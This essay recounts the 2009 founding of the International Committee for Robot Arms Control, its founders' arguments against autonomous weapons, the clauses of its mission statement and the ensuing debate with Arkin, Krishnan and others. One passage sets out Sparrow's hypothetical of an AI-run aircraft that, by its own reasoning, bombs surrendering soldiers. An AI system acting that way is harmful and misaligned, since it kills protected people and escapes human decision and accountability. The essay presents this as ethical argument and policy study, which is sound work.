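# The Founding of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009

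## The Sheffield meeting of September 2009

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a non-governmental organisation of academics that campaigns for international limits on military robots, and above all for a ban on weapons that choose and attack their targets without a human decision. Four people founded it in September 2009, at a two-day meeting in Sheffield, England: the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They came away with a name and a text of about half a page, ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), in which they called on the international community to begin urgent talks on arms control for military robots. (The International Committee of the Red Cross, the ICRC, is a different and much older body.)

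### Remote control and autonomy

Most military robots in use in 2009 were tele-operated, meaning that a person controlled them from a distance. The best known was the Predator, an uncrewed American aircraft 27 feet long. According to *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, by the defence analyst Peter Singer (2009), it could stay up for some 24 hours at heights of up to 26,000 feet, and it carried a day camera, an infrared camera and a cloud-piercing radar under its nose. Its crews mostly worked from air bases in the United States. The CIA and the Air Force armed their Predators after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and within a year the drones had struck some 115 targets in Afghanistan. Sparrow (2009) wrote in *Predators or Plowshares?* that an operator could now fly a whole combat tour without leaving Nevada, and kill people he had seen only on a screen. A person still watched the video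 and decided to fire, an arrangement the founders called "man in the loop".

In *Armed military robots*, an editorial looking back on their meeting, the four founders defined autonomous weapons as robot weapons "that once launched will select and engage targets without further human intervention" (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013). The US Army and Navy already had anti-missile systems with a fully automatic mode that tracked incoming projectiles and shot them down, according to Popular Science's *No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space, Pleads New Robot Arms Control Committee* (2009). These systems arguably fit the definition, but they are an awkward example of what the founders feared because they fire at missiles. Asaro made this distinction in a Carnegie Council interview, *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), saying that campaigners were not trying to ban missile defences,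 since these do not target people, or vehicles and buildings with people inside.

The founders were worried about machines choosing whom to attack. A drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it flies itself. The Global Hawk, a large American spy plane, takes off at the click of a mouse, follows its route by satellite navigation and lands when the operator tells it to, but it carries cameras and radar rather than weapons.

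International humanitarian law, which includes the Geneva Conventions, governs conduct in war, and two of its principles recur in the debate over robots. Discrimination requires that an attacker be able to tell combatants from non-combatants. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected loss of civilian life and property is excessive relative to the concrete military advantage. Sharkey argued that autonomous weapons would meet neither requirement, according to *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, the University of Sheffield's later account of his research.

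Arms control consists of agreements between states to ban or limit the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons. States can also agree on limits before a weapon is in wide use, which specialists call preventive arms control. Autonomous weapons remained a candidate for preventive arms control for years after the Sheffield meeting because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, only precursors and technology demonstrators existed.

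The founders wanted arms control even though humanitarian law already applied, partly because they also worried about drones with human pilots. A drone circling just outside another country's airspace can bring the two countries closer to fighting even if its pilot fully obeys the laws of war. Altmann and colleagues held that all armed unmanned systems, including remote-controlled ones, raised concerns about peace and international stability.

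### Military robots in the 2000s

American forces had no robots on the ground when they invaded Iraq in 2003. By Singer's count, they had 150 there at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later, and about 12,000, of nearly two dozen types, at the end of 2008.

Much of the work Singer describes these 12,000 robots doing was bomb disposal, at a time when roadside bombs accounted for 40% of American troop deaths in Iraq. A soldier would drive a PackBot, a tracked robot the size of a lawn mower, up to a suspicious object, study it through the robot's camera and take the bomb apart with the robot's gripper, from a safe distance. Some robots were beginning to carry weapons, though. The firm Foster-Miller had built SWORDS, a remote-controlled robot with a mount for a machine gun, a grenade launcher or rockets, and Singer called it the first armed robot designed to roam the battlefield. Soldiers in one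 unit had already improvised an armed robot by putting Claymore mines on a $5,000 scouting robot that looked like a toy truck. They sent it down alleys where they suspected an ambush.

Similar caution applies to the figures for aircraft. The US military owned 5,331 drones by 2008, almost double its number of manned fighter planes, but the most popular model was the Raven, a four-pound aircraft that soldiers throw by hand to see over the next hill. The Predator fleet was far smaller, though it grew from fewer than 10 in 2001 to some 180 in 2007, with another 150 planned. It still could not meet demand. Officers estimated that they received requests for 300 hours of Predator imagery a day and could supply a little over 100.

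Congress had pushed for unmanned weapons before any of these wars began. In 2000, Singer wrote, Senator John Warner, then chairman of the Armed Services Committee, got two targets into the Pentagon's budget. By 2010 one-third of the aircraft designed to attack behind enemy lines were to be unmanned, and by 2015 one-third of ground combat vehicles were to be driverless. The budget law for that year, the U.S. Congress' *Enactment of Fiscal Year 2001 National Defense Authorization Act* (2000), cleared the Senate on 12 October. Singer traced the targets largely to a belief in Washington that the public would no longer put up with casualties. This belief bears on one of the founders' main fears, that governments would find it easier to start a war if they could send machines. A remotely piloted bomber would have counted toward the targets, which did not specifically call for autonomous weapons.

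### What the planners wrote about autonomy

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* (2007) included the military's long-range plans for autonomy and covered 25 years of development on land, at sea and in the air. American commanders' immediate priorities were fairly modest, but the longer-term plans were more ambitious. Commanders first wanted reconnaissance, then the identification and precise location of targets. Gilmore (2007), in *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, covered the press conference at which Dyke Weatherington, a senior Pentagon official for unmanned aircraft, presented the roadmap. According to the copy of the story carried by DefenceTalk, Weatherington told reporters that the roadmap "projects an increasing level of autonomy" and that artificial intelligence might one day produce "thinking" systems for jobs such as suppressing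 enemy air defences.

The Air Force went into more detail in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan*. Its leaders approved the plan on 23 June 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009), about three months before the Sheffield meeting. The planners expected that by 2047 technology could cut the military decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act) to micro- or nanoseconds, far too fast for a person to take part. Humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, while advances in AI would let the systems make combat decisions within legal and policy limits "without necessarily requiring human input".

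Planners at the U.S. Air Force wrote that political and military leaders would have to resolve several legal and ethical questions before anyone authorised a machine to make lethal decisions: whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances to use it, who is responsible for mistakes, and what limits to place on the machines' autonomy. Commanders would be able to adjust the level of autonomy by mission, and humans would keep the power to override the system at any moment. The planners wanted the ethical discussion to take place soon, so that it could guide the technology.

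The Air Force was also asking for a debate, but it seems to have had in mind one among American leaders about American weapons. The founders complained that governments were not talking to one another. Altmann and colleagues wrote that autonomous weapons had been appearing in the roadmaps of all the US forces since the early 2000s, while there had been "no international discussion amongst state actors" about the ethical, humanitarian and human rights issues. They were campaigners writing four years after the event, and "all" may be an overstatement. The later record supports their claim that states were not discussing these issues with one another. The members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty forum that eventually took up the subject, did not agree to hold an expert meeting on it until November 2013.

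### The four founders and their meeting

Sharkey had been trying to start that discussion largely through the press. In August 2009, a month before the meeting, he gave a briefing that led to dramatic newspaper stories. He explained in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) that he sought the attention because unmanned vehicles were now being used to kill, not only to watch. He had also taken the case to a military audience in a keynote address to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Times Higher Education reported that he warned there of the first steps towards a robot arms race and of an "urgent need for the international community to assess the risks".

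Sharkey was professor of artificial intelligence and robotics and professor of public engagement at the University of Sheffield. He had spent years studying how robots learn and navigate, and in 2005 he turned to the ethics of using them, particularly in war.

Altmann was a physicist at Dortmund University of Technology in Germany and also a peace researcher, which made him the founder whose field normally covered arms control.

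Asaro was a philosopher at Rutgers University in New Jersey who also made documentary films. By October 2010 he had moved to the department of media studies and film at the New School in New York.

Sparrow was a senior lecturer in philosophy and bioethics at Monash University in Melbourne. Press reports placed him at Monash's Centre for Human Bioethics, which is presumably why some of them called him a bioethicist.

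The four had read one another's papers before they met and found they shared concerns about military plans for armed unmanned systems, especially autonomous ones. Three of them gathered in Sheffield and one joined electronically; the editorial does not identify which. The figure of two days comes from Moral Machines' *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry?* (2009), a blog post of 1 October. The founders published little else about the talks. Altmann and colleagues acknowledged "different as well as shared concerns", and wrote that everyone felt something needed to be done. They were able to agree on setting up a committee with a short list of demands.

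### How the press took it

*New Scientist* reported the founding on 30 September 2009 under the headline *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots*. The article began by reporting that a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher had set up a committee "to campaign for limits on robotic military hardware". ICRAC later included this opening in the press archive on its website.

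*Popular Science* picked the story up from *New Scientist* and treated it more lightly. Its writer led with the demands to keep robots out of space and away from nuclear weapons, and supposed that characters from *Battlestar Galactica* and *Terminator* would agree. The article left out the demand for a ban on armed autonomous machines, arguably the most consequential one, but mentioned the founders' fear that such machines might start conflicts on their own. It also reported that the four founders hoped to recruit more people to help monitor the arming of robots. The writer doubted that they had begun in time, since thousands of unmanned vehicles were already operating in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the Air Force had trained hundreds of drone pilots. But the writer also noted that much of the military was wary of full autonomy, and that the Air Force had recently sent a manned fighter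 to destroy a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, after its operators lost control of it.

The robotics blog BotJunkie was blunter, calling the committee "Well Intentioned But Kinda Ridiculous". Sharkey wrote a reply, and the blogger, Evan Ackerman, responded to it. The science-fiction jokes persisted, and in 2013 the founders still listed the difficulty of telling fact from science fiction among the problems of writing about military robots. Sharkey had himself said in August 2009 that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction".

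The harshest criticism came a year later, after the group's first workshop in Berlin. The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* (2010) mostly mocks the founders' credentials, but it also argues that if American drones stopped flying over Afghanistan and Pakistan, manned bombers would probably replace them, and their strikes would be far bloodier. This argument deserves an answer where the Predator is concerned. It has much less force against a ban on autonomous weapons, because a state could comply with one by keeping its drones and leaving the decision to their operators. Sparrow had already conceded much of the argument in the spring of 2009. He wrote that shelling from a battleship miles offshore, or bombing a whole area from a B-52, hardly involves much respect for the individuals underneath, so unease about killing by remote control could not justify arms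 control on its own.

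## What the four founders had argued before they met

All four founders had studied military robots before September 2009, but their main objections differed. *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons*, a 2008 post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, identified three questions that researchers and bloggers were debating: whether a machine could make ethical decisions about targets, who would answer for its mistakes, and whether governments would lose a reason to settle disputes peacefully once they could fight without risking their soldiers' lives. Sharkey had written mostly about targets, Sparrow about blame and Asaro about the decision to go to war. Altmann's main concern, the effect of armed robots on the military balance between states, was not among the three.

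### Sparrow on responsibility

Sparrow (2010) recalled in an interview that he came to the subject while writing about the ethics of toys such as Sony's robot dog Aibo, when he noticed how much robotics research the military paid for.

The paper that followed, Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), centers on an imagined case. An aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There is no targeting error or confusion in its orders. The machine understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when a machine does it.

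Sparrow's premise was that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He wrote that if we kill people and no one accepts responsibility, we treat them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because prosecutors cannot deter war crimes if there is never anyone to prosecute. He accepted that no one is to blame for some accidents, but objected to weapons that typically leave no one to blame. He thought anti-personnel mines were already an example.

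He then considered who could be blamed. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyers that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong target, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More fundamentally, a machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

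Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and this works well for artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells will land off target, and answers for them. Sparrow accepted the same reasoning for the weapons of his day. He thought it would no longer apply once a machine really chose its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence what the machine did without determining it, and a court would be punishing the officer for a decision the officer did not make.

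That leaves the machine itself to blame, but Sparrow held that we can blame only what we can punish, and that punishment has to involve suffering. We could imprison or destroy a robot, or fine it if it earned wages, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubted that any machine would ever meet this condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to war to spare our soldiers because it would count as one of them.

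Sparrow compared robots to child soldiers. A child soldier makes real decisions, so the adults in command do not fully control what happens, yet the child does not understand enough to deserve the blame. Sparrow expected robots to reach a similar position between tool and person and stay there for the foreseeable future.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is probably the one about the commander. An officer who sends an unpredictable machine into a town can be blamed for that decision, even if he or she did not pick each target. Sparrow thought this was unfair to the officer, but it seems much less unfair if the officer knew the risk and could have used something else. Asaro, who shared many of Sparrow's worries, came close to this view in *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (Asaro 2010), an interview he gave in the summer of 2009. If the people who send a robot accept responsibility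 for destroying the target, and answer for it when the target turns out to be a school, then using a robot rather than a missile "makes little difference". He feared that they would escape blame by pointing to a safety mechanism that should have prevented it. Legislators could address that by refusing to accept the excuse.

Sparrow's argument also concerns a machine that acts on its own beliefs and values and revises them as it learns, which is far more than the founders' later definition of an autonomous weapon required. The US Air Force was already developing LOCAAS, a small turbine-powered munition that would search 33 square miles, identify targets and choose among three warhead settings. LOCAAS fits the founders' definition, but under Sparrow's distinction it seems to belong with artillery, where the commander can fairly take the blame, so his argument does not obviously support a ban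 on it.

Another part of *Killer Robots* matters more for arms control. Sparrow asked the manager of Future Combat Systems, the US Army's project for a largely robotic force, whether a person would approve each decision to fire, and the manager very quickly insisted that one would. Sparrow did not expect this to last, because air combat was becoming too fast for human reactions and enemies would attack the radio links between robots and their operators. Once one country could field robots that needed no operator, every other country would have a strong incentive to follow. This worry about competition between states holds even if commanders can take the blame after all.

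### Sharkey on civilians and soldiers

Sharkey told Times Higher Education that he became aware of the threat in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force plans. In an August 2007 *Guardian* article, excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), he complained that people were about to give life-and-death decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He was not worried about super-intelligent machines taking over the world.

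A US Navy document had suggested avoiding the ethical problem by having men target men and machines target machines. Sharkey (2008), in *The grim reality of robots at war*, replied that a robot cannot attack a weapon without attacking the person holding it, and cannot reliably tell what is a weapon. For example, a robot might shoot a child who points her ice cream at it to offer to share.

Sharkey gave his fullest account of the technical problem in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009). Cameras, lasers and infrared sensors might show that something is a human being, but little else. Even with perfect sensors, a programmer writing "if civilian, do not shoot" would need a definition of a civilian that a computer could use, and the laws of war do not contain one. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey admitted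 that if every combatant wore a clearly marked uniform, robots might be little worse than conventional bombardment. But armies wanted robots for fighting insurgents, where a soldier has to work out what people intend. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

Better sensors would not solve the problem of proportionality, because nobody has a formula for how many bystanders' lives the death of one insurgent is worth. Commanders judge this subjectively, and they also have to allow for bad intelligence. In 2002 the CIA's Predator operators mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and killed three people, reportedly locals looking for scrap metal. The example is awkward for Sharkey because humans made the mistake. He replied that humans can answer for their errors, whereas a robot would care no more about being switched off than his washing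 machine would.

His legal claim was more modest than his technical one. In 2008 he wrote that autonomous robots violate basic principles of just war. A year later he conceded that governments with the political will could find legal arguments that "leave no room for complaints". They could, for example, confine the robots to a "kill box", an area commanders have marked for attack, and treat the operation like a bombing raid.

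He also described the BLU-108, an American submunition that parachutes towards the ground and releases four warheads, each of which searches for hot objects of a certain height. Over a civilian area it would destroy buses and lorries. According to Sharkey, it stays within humanitarian law only because a person decides where to drop it. Its footprint is 820 feet, while a mobile robot can go as far as its fuel or battery allows. The University of Sheffield's later summary of his argument omits his concession that the BLU-108 is lawful. Sharkey wanted new law largely because he could see how states might argue that existing law allowed the robots.

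### What has changed since 2009

At a meeting in London a month before the founding, Sharkey said that technology able to tell friend from foe reliably was at least 50 years away (Palmer, 2009, *Call for debate on killer robots*). An article in Scientific American from the same period illustrated the point by noting that computers could not pick out a cow in a barnyard scene.

Software now routinely finds cows, cars and people in moving video, and *Warfare* (2026) describes automated weapons as already present on the battlefield and increasingly capable of replacing human soldiers. Recognising a civilian is harder than recognising a person, because it can depend on what the person means to do. But researchers now test machines on tasks much closer to a commander's job. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) assesses the targeting behaviour of large language models against humanitarian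 law and a "Non-combatant Casualty Value", a US military concept that sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm.

A casualty threshold gives the machine the number that Sharkey said it lacked, but it does not tell anyone what that number should be. Asaro had anticipated this in his interview, where he said that methods for putting a value on lives and targets treat people as "oracles of value judgements" and do not work the values out independently. So this part of Sharkey's case holds up fairly well, though it is now as much an objection to whoever sets the threshold as to the machine.

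The argument based on machines' perception has held up less well. Sharkey proposed banning autonomous weapons until they could comply with the rules of war, so the ban would lapse if the technology improved enough.

### Arkin's reply

The best-known opponent of the founders' view was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research was funded by the US Army. He proposed an "ethical governor", a control module containing the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which would stop a robot from firing if the shot would break them. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he argued that robots with such restraints could ultimately behave more humanely than soldiers, and he stressed the word "ultimately".

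Arkin did not think that soldiers set a very high standard. He argued that they kill out of fear, anger and revenge, and that under stress they ignore whatever does not fit what they already believe. He cited the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly, it is thought, because its crew ignored information in this way. He argued that a robot need not have these failings. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and report war crimes by the soldiers around it.

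Arkin's strongest point, though, is about self-preservation. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching man is armed may die if he waits, so he shoots, whereas a robot can wait. Asaro's interview supports this point. He thought commando raids in Afghanistan probably killed more civilians than drones did, partly because commandos are vulnerable and want to stay alive. Nearly every household there kept guns, and people who heard shooting in the street naturally came out with theirs.

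Arkin listed eleven objections to his own proposal, including responsibility, the difficulty of discrimination and the danger of making wars easier to start. He put off answering most of them, saying only that some were easy to dismiss and that designers could meet others, for instance by using robots in very narrow tactical situations. He was not keen on the weapons themselves either. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes his hope that they "will never be needed in the present or the future".

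Asaro rather liked the governor as a device that would warn human operators and make them override it before they could fire, but he did not believe that it could outperform people in general. With enough work, programmers can build a system that beats human judgement in any well-defined case, but war keeps producing new cases. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode mistook a British Tornado and an American F-18 for enemy missiles and shot both down. Asaro added that the laws of war need interpretation, so engineers would be programming the robot with their own reading of the law. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the related question of how anyone can ensure that a robot with a governor classifies the situation correctly. If the robot mistakes a civilian for a soldier, a rule against shooting civilians will not stop it from firing.

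Asaro would have opposed autonomous weapons even if Arkin had been right about discrimination, because it can be wrong to kill a legitimate target. Most people think it is immoral to shoot retreating soldiers just before a certain victory, though the law permits it. On some versions of just war theory, killing an enemy is justified only if they also pose an actual threat, and it is unclear whether someone who threatens only a robot does.

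Sparrow later moved some way towards Arkin. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he reviewed two rounds of the debate between Arkin and his critics. He concluded that none of the criticisms he reviewed showed that autonomous weapons were inherently incapable of discrimination, or that using them in certain limited roles had to be wrong. He still thought that using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He also still supported a prohibition, but based it on the foundations of just war theory and the respect we owe to enemies, which he admitted was a weaker basis than critics had sometimes claimed. Respect for enemies was already behind his remark about vermin in 2007.

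### Asaro on the decision to go to war

Asaro's paper, *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), started from the just war theory of the philosopher Michael Walzer, which separates the justice of starting a war from the justice of how people fight it. Most of the argument over robots concerned how they would fight, but Asaro also asked how they would affect the decision to start a war.

Asaro reasoned that democratic leaders suffer politically for fighting a war their citizens oppose, and that citizens judge a war's toll largely by the deaths of their own soldiers. Leaders have therefore learned to prefer relatively safe ways of fighting and to invest in technology that makes them safer still. Robot soldiers would continue this trend, and Asaro feared they would make it easier to take an unwilling nation to war. Sharkey made a similar argument more bluntly, in terms of body bags.

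An *H+ Magazine* article, quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, reports that Asaro concluded robot soldiers are neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under Walzer's theory. He also applied the theory to stranger questions, such as whether a third country could justly intervene if robots took over a nation. By the summer of 2009 he was much firmer and called for an international ban on all autonomous lethal systems.

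By then he also had a real example in the armed, remotely controlled drones that the United States was using in Pakistan, a country with which it was not at war. Asaro argued that without them, the United States would have had to choose between getting Pakistan's open consent, fighting a wider war, and launching raids that put pilots and commandos at risk.

One can object that a leader who starts an unnecessary war is to blame whatever the weapons, and that just war theory already condemns it. One can also object that body armour and field hospitals make war less deadly for the side that has them, and nobody wants to ban those. The first objection is right about blame, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to sign a treaty. States negotiate limits on weapons partly because they do not trust each other's leaders to be just. The second objection is harder to answer, and one covert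 campaign could not settle the empirical question of whether robots make wars more frequent.

### Altmann on stability

Altmann came to robots through his research on military uses of microsystems and then of nanotechnology. He covered nanotechnology in *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (Altmann, 2005) and in a book the following year. His research included uninhabited vehicles ranging from large to extremely small, and Altmann (2010) said in an interview that limits on them "figured high" in his recommendations.

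His method was to assess a technology against a list of criteria before armies adopted it widely. Some criteria concern law, specifically whether the technology would undermine arms control treaties or humanitarian law, or help in making weapons of mass destruction. Others concern stability, including whether it would make a military confrontation more dangerous, set off an arms race or spread to new owners. The rest cover harm to people, the environment and society, including in peacetime. He wanted governments to weigh a weapon's short-term military advantage against its probable long-term effects on security, including their own.

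An armed Predator gets a mixed result on these criteria. It need not fail on humanitarian law, because its pilot can obey that law about as well as the pilot of a manned bomber, although a version that chose its own targets might fail. It does worse on stability. If two hostile states patrol a border with armed drones, each has less warning of an attack and more reason to shoot early, and between nuclear powers even a conventional clash could escalate. British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010) reports that Altmann, in a talk in London in May 2010, also predicted that other states were likely to acquire armed drones too if the American programmes succeeded.

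In a 2013 article, Altmann noted that the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe already limited the numbers of most land and air vehicles there, with or without a crew, and allowed inspections. If states would not ban armed uninhabited vehicles outright, he wanted similar limits in other regions. He would still have banned all small armed vehicles, and attacks without a human decision in each case. The European treaty has not been a very durable model, since Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023.

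### Agreement and disagreement

Altmann and Asaro worried about all armed robots, while the other two founders worried only about autonomous ones. Asaro's argument about going to war applies to any weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger, and his last article before the Sheffield meeting was about the ethics of tele-operated systems.

Sharkey and Sparrow both distinguished autonomous weapons from remote-controlled ones. Sharkey wrote that remote-controlled machines carry "only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike". Sparrow's argument about blame also depends on the machine making decisions, although he saw that the distinction could be unclear. For example, a fighter pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile makes the final decision but relies on the computer for the facts. By 2009 Sparrow, too, was proposing arms control for remotely piloted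 systems as well as autonomous ones.

The four also differed over what might change their minds. Better machine perception would remove much of Sharkey's objection, little of Sparrow's and none of Altmann's, since a drone that never hits a civilian can still start a war. Asaro held that even a machine that distinguished civilians from combatants better than a human should not be allowed to decide to kill.

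They could all agree, however, that states should be negotiating. In the same interview, a few weeks before the meeting in Sheffield, Asaro praised the United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space for trying to keep weapons out of orbit, and asked, "Perhaps we could form a UN committee on the peaceful uses of robotics?"

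## The 2009 mission statement, clause by clause

In the end the founders did not ask for a UN committee. Their mission statement named neither a forum nor a deadline for the talks they wanted on "an arms control regime". They proposed that the talks consider five matters:

- whether military robots lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems;
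- limits on the range and weapons of remote-controlled systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
- a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned systems;
- a ban on developing, deploying and using robot space weapons.

Because the statement uses the verb "consider", a government could have joined talks on these terms without accepting any of the bans. But in the item on autonomous weapons, the founders also asserted that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They did not intend discussion to change this moral judgement.

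The combination probably helped four people with different worries sign the same text. The flat assertion also made a good slogan. Mark Gubrud, who took part in the Berlin workshop, gave his personal view in a 2012 ICRAC essay, *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*. He argued that "machines shall not decide to kill" could be the "kernel" of a convention that would naturally cover the group's wider goals. That seems optimistic, because a rule about who decides to fire does not limit how many remote-controlled drones a state may keep near its neighbour's border.

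### The threshold of conflict

The item on the threshold of conflict is a reason for adopting the other four and would not itself forbid anything. Sparrow had used nearly the same phrase that spring in *Predators or Plowshares?*, where it covered both Asaro's worry that leaders will go to war more readily if they expect few casualties and the separate problem of war starting by accident.

Altmann had the same fear about armed drones patrolling a border. Sparrow added that such patrols could be nearly continuous, because Predator crews work in shifts. Rivals might send more robots to shadow the drones, ready to destroy them, and an accident might then start a war.

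### Autonomous weapons

The proposed ban would not cover remote-controlled drones, but it would prohibit states from developing or using a drone that picks out a convoy and attacks it on its own.

"Development" is the awkward word here. Sparrow had already pointed out that university research on robot soccer, pattern recognition and search-and-rescue robots has obvious military uses. A treaty would have to define forbidden research without covering so much ordinary computer science that nobody could comply. He tentatively suggested drawing the line at the integration of artificial intelligence and weapons. He also noted that the treaties on chemical and biological weapons face a similar problem and manage it to some extent.

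The item's ban is also broader than its principle, since it covers every armed autonomous system and not only decisions to kill people. Anti-missile systems already in service would fall under the ban as written, although they hardly conflict with the principle. The founders made no exceptions in 2009, though the Berlin Statement a year later allowed for some.

Altmann's own view was less absolute than the sentence he had signed. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* (2010), he argued that existing humanitarian law should in principle rule out autonomous attack for one or two decades, because artificial intelligence would not match human reasoning before then. He still wanted an explicit rule because he expected military and political pressure to bring the weapons in sooner. He granted that if robots one day consistently outperformed people, the law would arguably require armies to replace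 humans with them. He added that machines this capable would bring dangers well beyond war, and that a general ban on developing them might then be the rational choice.

He based his timetable on the slow progress of the previous fifty years and on the RoboCup project, whose organisers hoped a robot team could beat the football world champions by mid-century. AI has since advanced much faster than that record suggested, so his concession matters more now than it did in 2010.

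### Remote-controlled weapons

Under the statement, states would keep their remote-controlled weapons but accept limits on them, for which the founders gave no figures. One possible model is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries that restricts exports of drones able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Altmann thought its rules useful but one-sided, because some exporters do not belong to it and it does not restrict the members' own arsenals. He wanted treaties that would bind all the relevant countries.

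The words about threatening postures concern where a state puts its drones. It could fly armed drones over its own territory, for example, but might have to stop keeping a squadron on permanent patrol just off a rival's coast. Altmann also wanted every remote-controlled weapon to self-destruct if it lost contact with its operator, but the founders left this requirement out of the statement.

### Nuclear weapons and space weapons

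In 2009, some American strategists were discussing whether the next nuclear bomber should fly without a crew. The nuclear item would forbid uncrewed nuclear bombers but still allow crewed ones. Altmann feared that nuclear drones would undermine existing treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1987 to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and a country that built a nuclear drone with such a range could insist that the drone was not a missile.

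The founders' wording was too broad, though, because a ballistic missile has no crew either. The Pentagon excluded missiles from its definition of unmanned vehicles, but the founders offered no definition, so on a literal reading they were proposing to abolish every nuclear missile. They presumably did not mean this, and in later texts they asked only for a ban on new kinds of unmanned nuclear weapons.

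The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already prohibits weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not ban most other weapons. The founders' ban would cover a satellite built to ram another country's satellite. A satellite that docks with others to repair them is a harder case, because it could also disable them. Altmann later proposed managing such satellites with traffic rules and greater openness. Since almost any weapon in orbit would lack a crew, the founders were in practice asking for a ban on space weapons in general, a much older demand.

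### Where the clauses may have come from

The founders have not explained who contributed what, but their earlier writings offer some clues. In *Predators or Plowshares?* Sparrow recommended starting with limits on the range of armed robots and the length of their missions. If states refused, they should at least stop deploying armed robots close to other countries in peacetime. Failing that, they should limit the destructive power of the weapons that long-range robots carry. The item on remote-controlled systems covers range, weapons and threatening deployment, so it probably draws a good deal on this article. But the founders dropped the limit on mission length and listed together what Sparrow had offered as a series of fallbacks.

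The three bans look more like Altmann's work. For several years he had recommended that states unwilling to ban all armed uninhabited vehicles at least ban autonomous attack, very small vehicles, new types of nuclear carrier and space weapons. The mission statement has a counterpart to each of these except the ban on very small vehicles. Sparrow's article contains no nuclear proposal and only a sentence on robots in space. Attributing the bans to Altmann is also an inference, and a weaker one, because the four had read one another's papers and could have picked up the ideas from any of them.

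The statement is much firmer on autonomous weapons than Sparrow had been a few months earlier. He called it "sensible" to look for some way to resist the drive towards them, but presented even that suggestion as controversial, and advised "extreme caution, if at all".

### Could a ban work?

Armin Krishnan, a security scholar who published a book on autonomous weapons in 2009, shared many of the founders' worries and expected robots to be able to replace most soldiers within one or two decades. But he thought an outright ban was unlikely to succeed and might not be desirable, because the United States would not agree to one, and if Western countries held back alone, others would get ahead of them. Inspectors would also need access to a robot's control software and memory, which he thought too intrusive for states to accept. He preferred to ban certain offensive weapons and write special rules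 for defensive ones. E-IR's *Author profile* summarises a 2013 article in which he took roughly the same position, favouring international limits on autonomous weapons, especially in offensive roles.

Krishnan proposed restrictions instead of a ban. Armies would use autonomous weapons only in areas where reconnaissance had found nothing but military targets, and never among civilians. The weapons would have limited range and firepower, a switch that disabled them after a set time, and no software that could learn.

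In his 2013 article on arms control, Altmann agreed that such rules would be better than nothing but doubted that they were any easier to enforce. Refugees may wander into a cleared area, so someone might have to watch it constantly by video, which would remove much of the military advantage of autonomy. To confirm that a weapon's software cannot learn, inspectors would need even deeper access to it than a ban on autonomous attack requires. Altmann's argument seems stronger. According to ICRAC, Krishnan himself signed the Berlin Statement in 2010, which includes a ban on autonomous weapons.

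Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had written a book on building moral machines, were closer to the founders. They believed that machines should never decide to start using lethal force, but they saw serious difficulties in defining autonomy and in verifying what a robot can do, according to a 2013 paper by Altmann and colleagues. Wallach and Allen suggested that the American president begin with an executive order limiting when the country's autonomous weapons could initiate lethal action. If other countries followed, the limit might become a principle of humanitarian law without a negotiated arms control treaty.

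They conceded that the proposal was centred on the United States. It also depended on the US government, which Wallach did not much trust on this subject. The Pentagon had issued a directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, read it as an attempt to calm the public and block restrictions.

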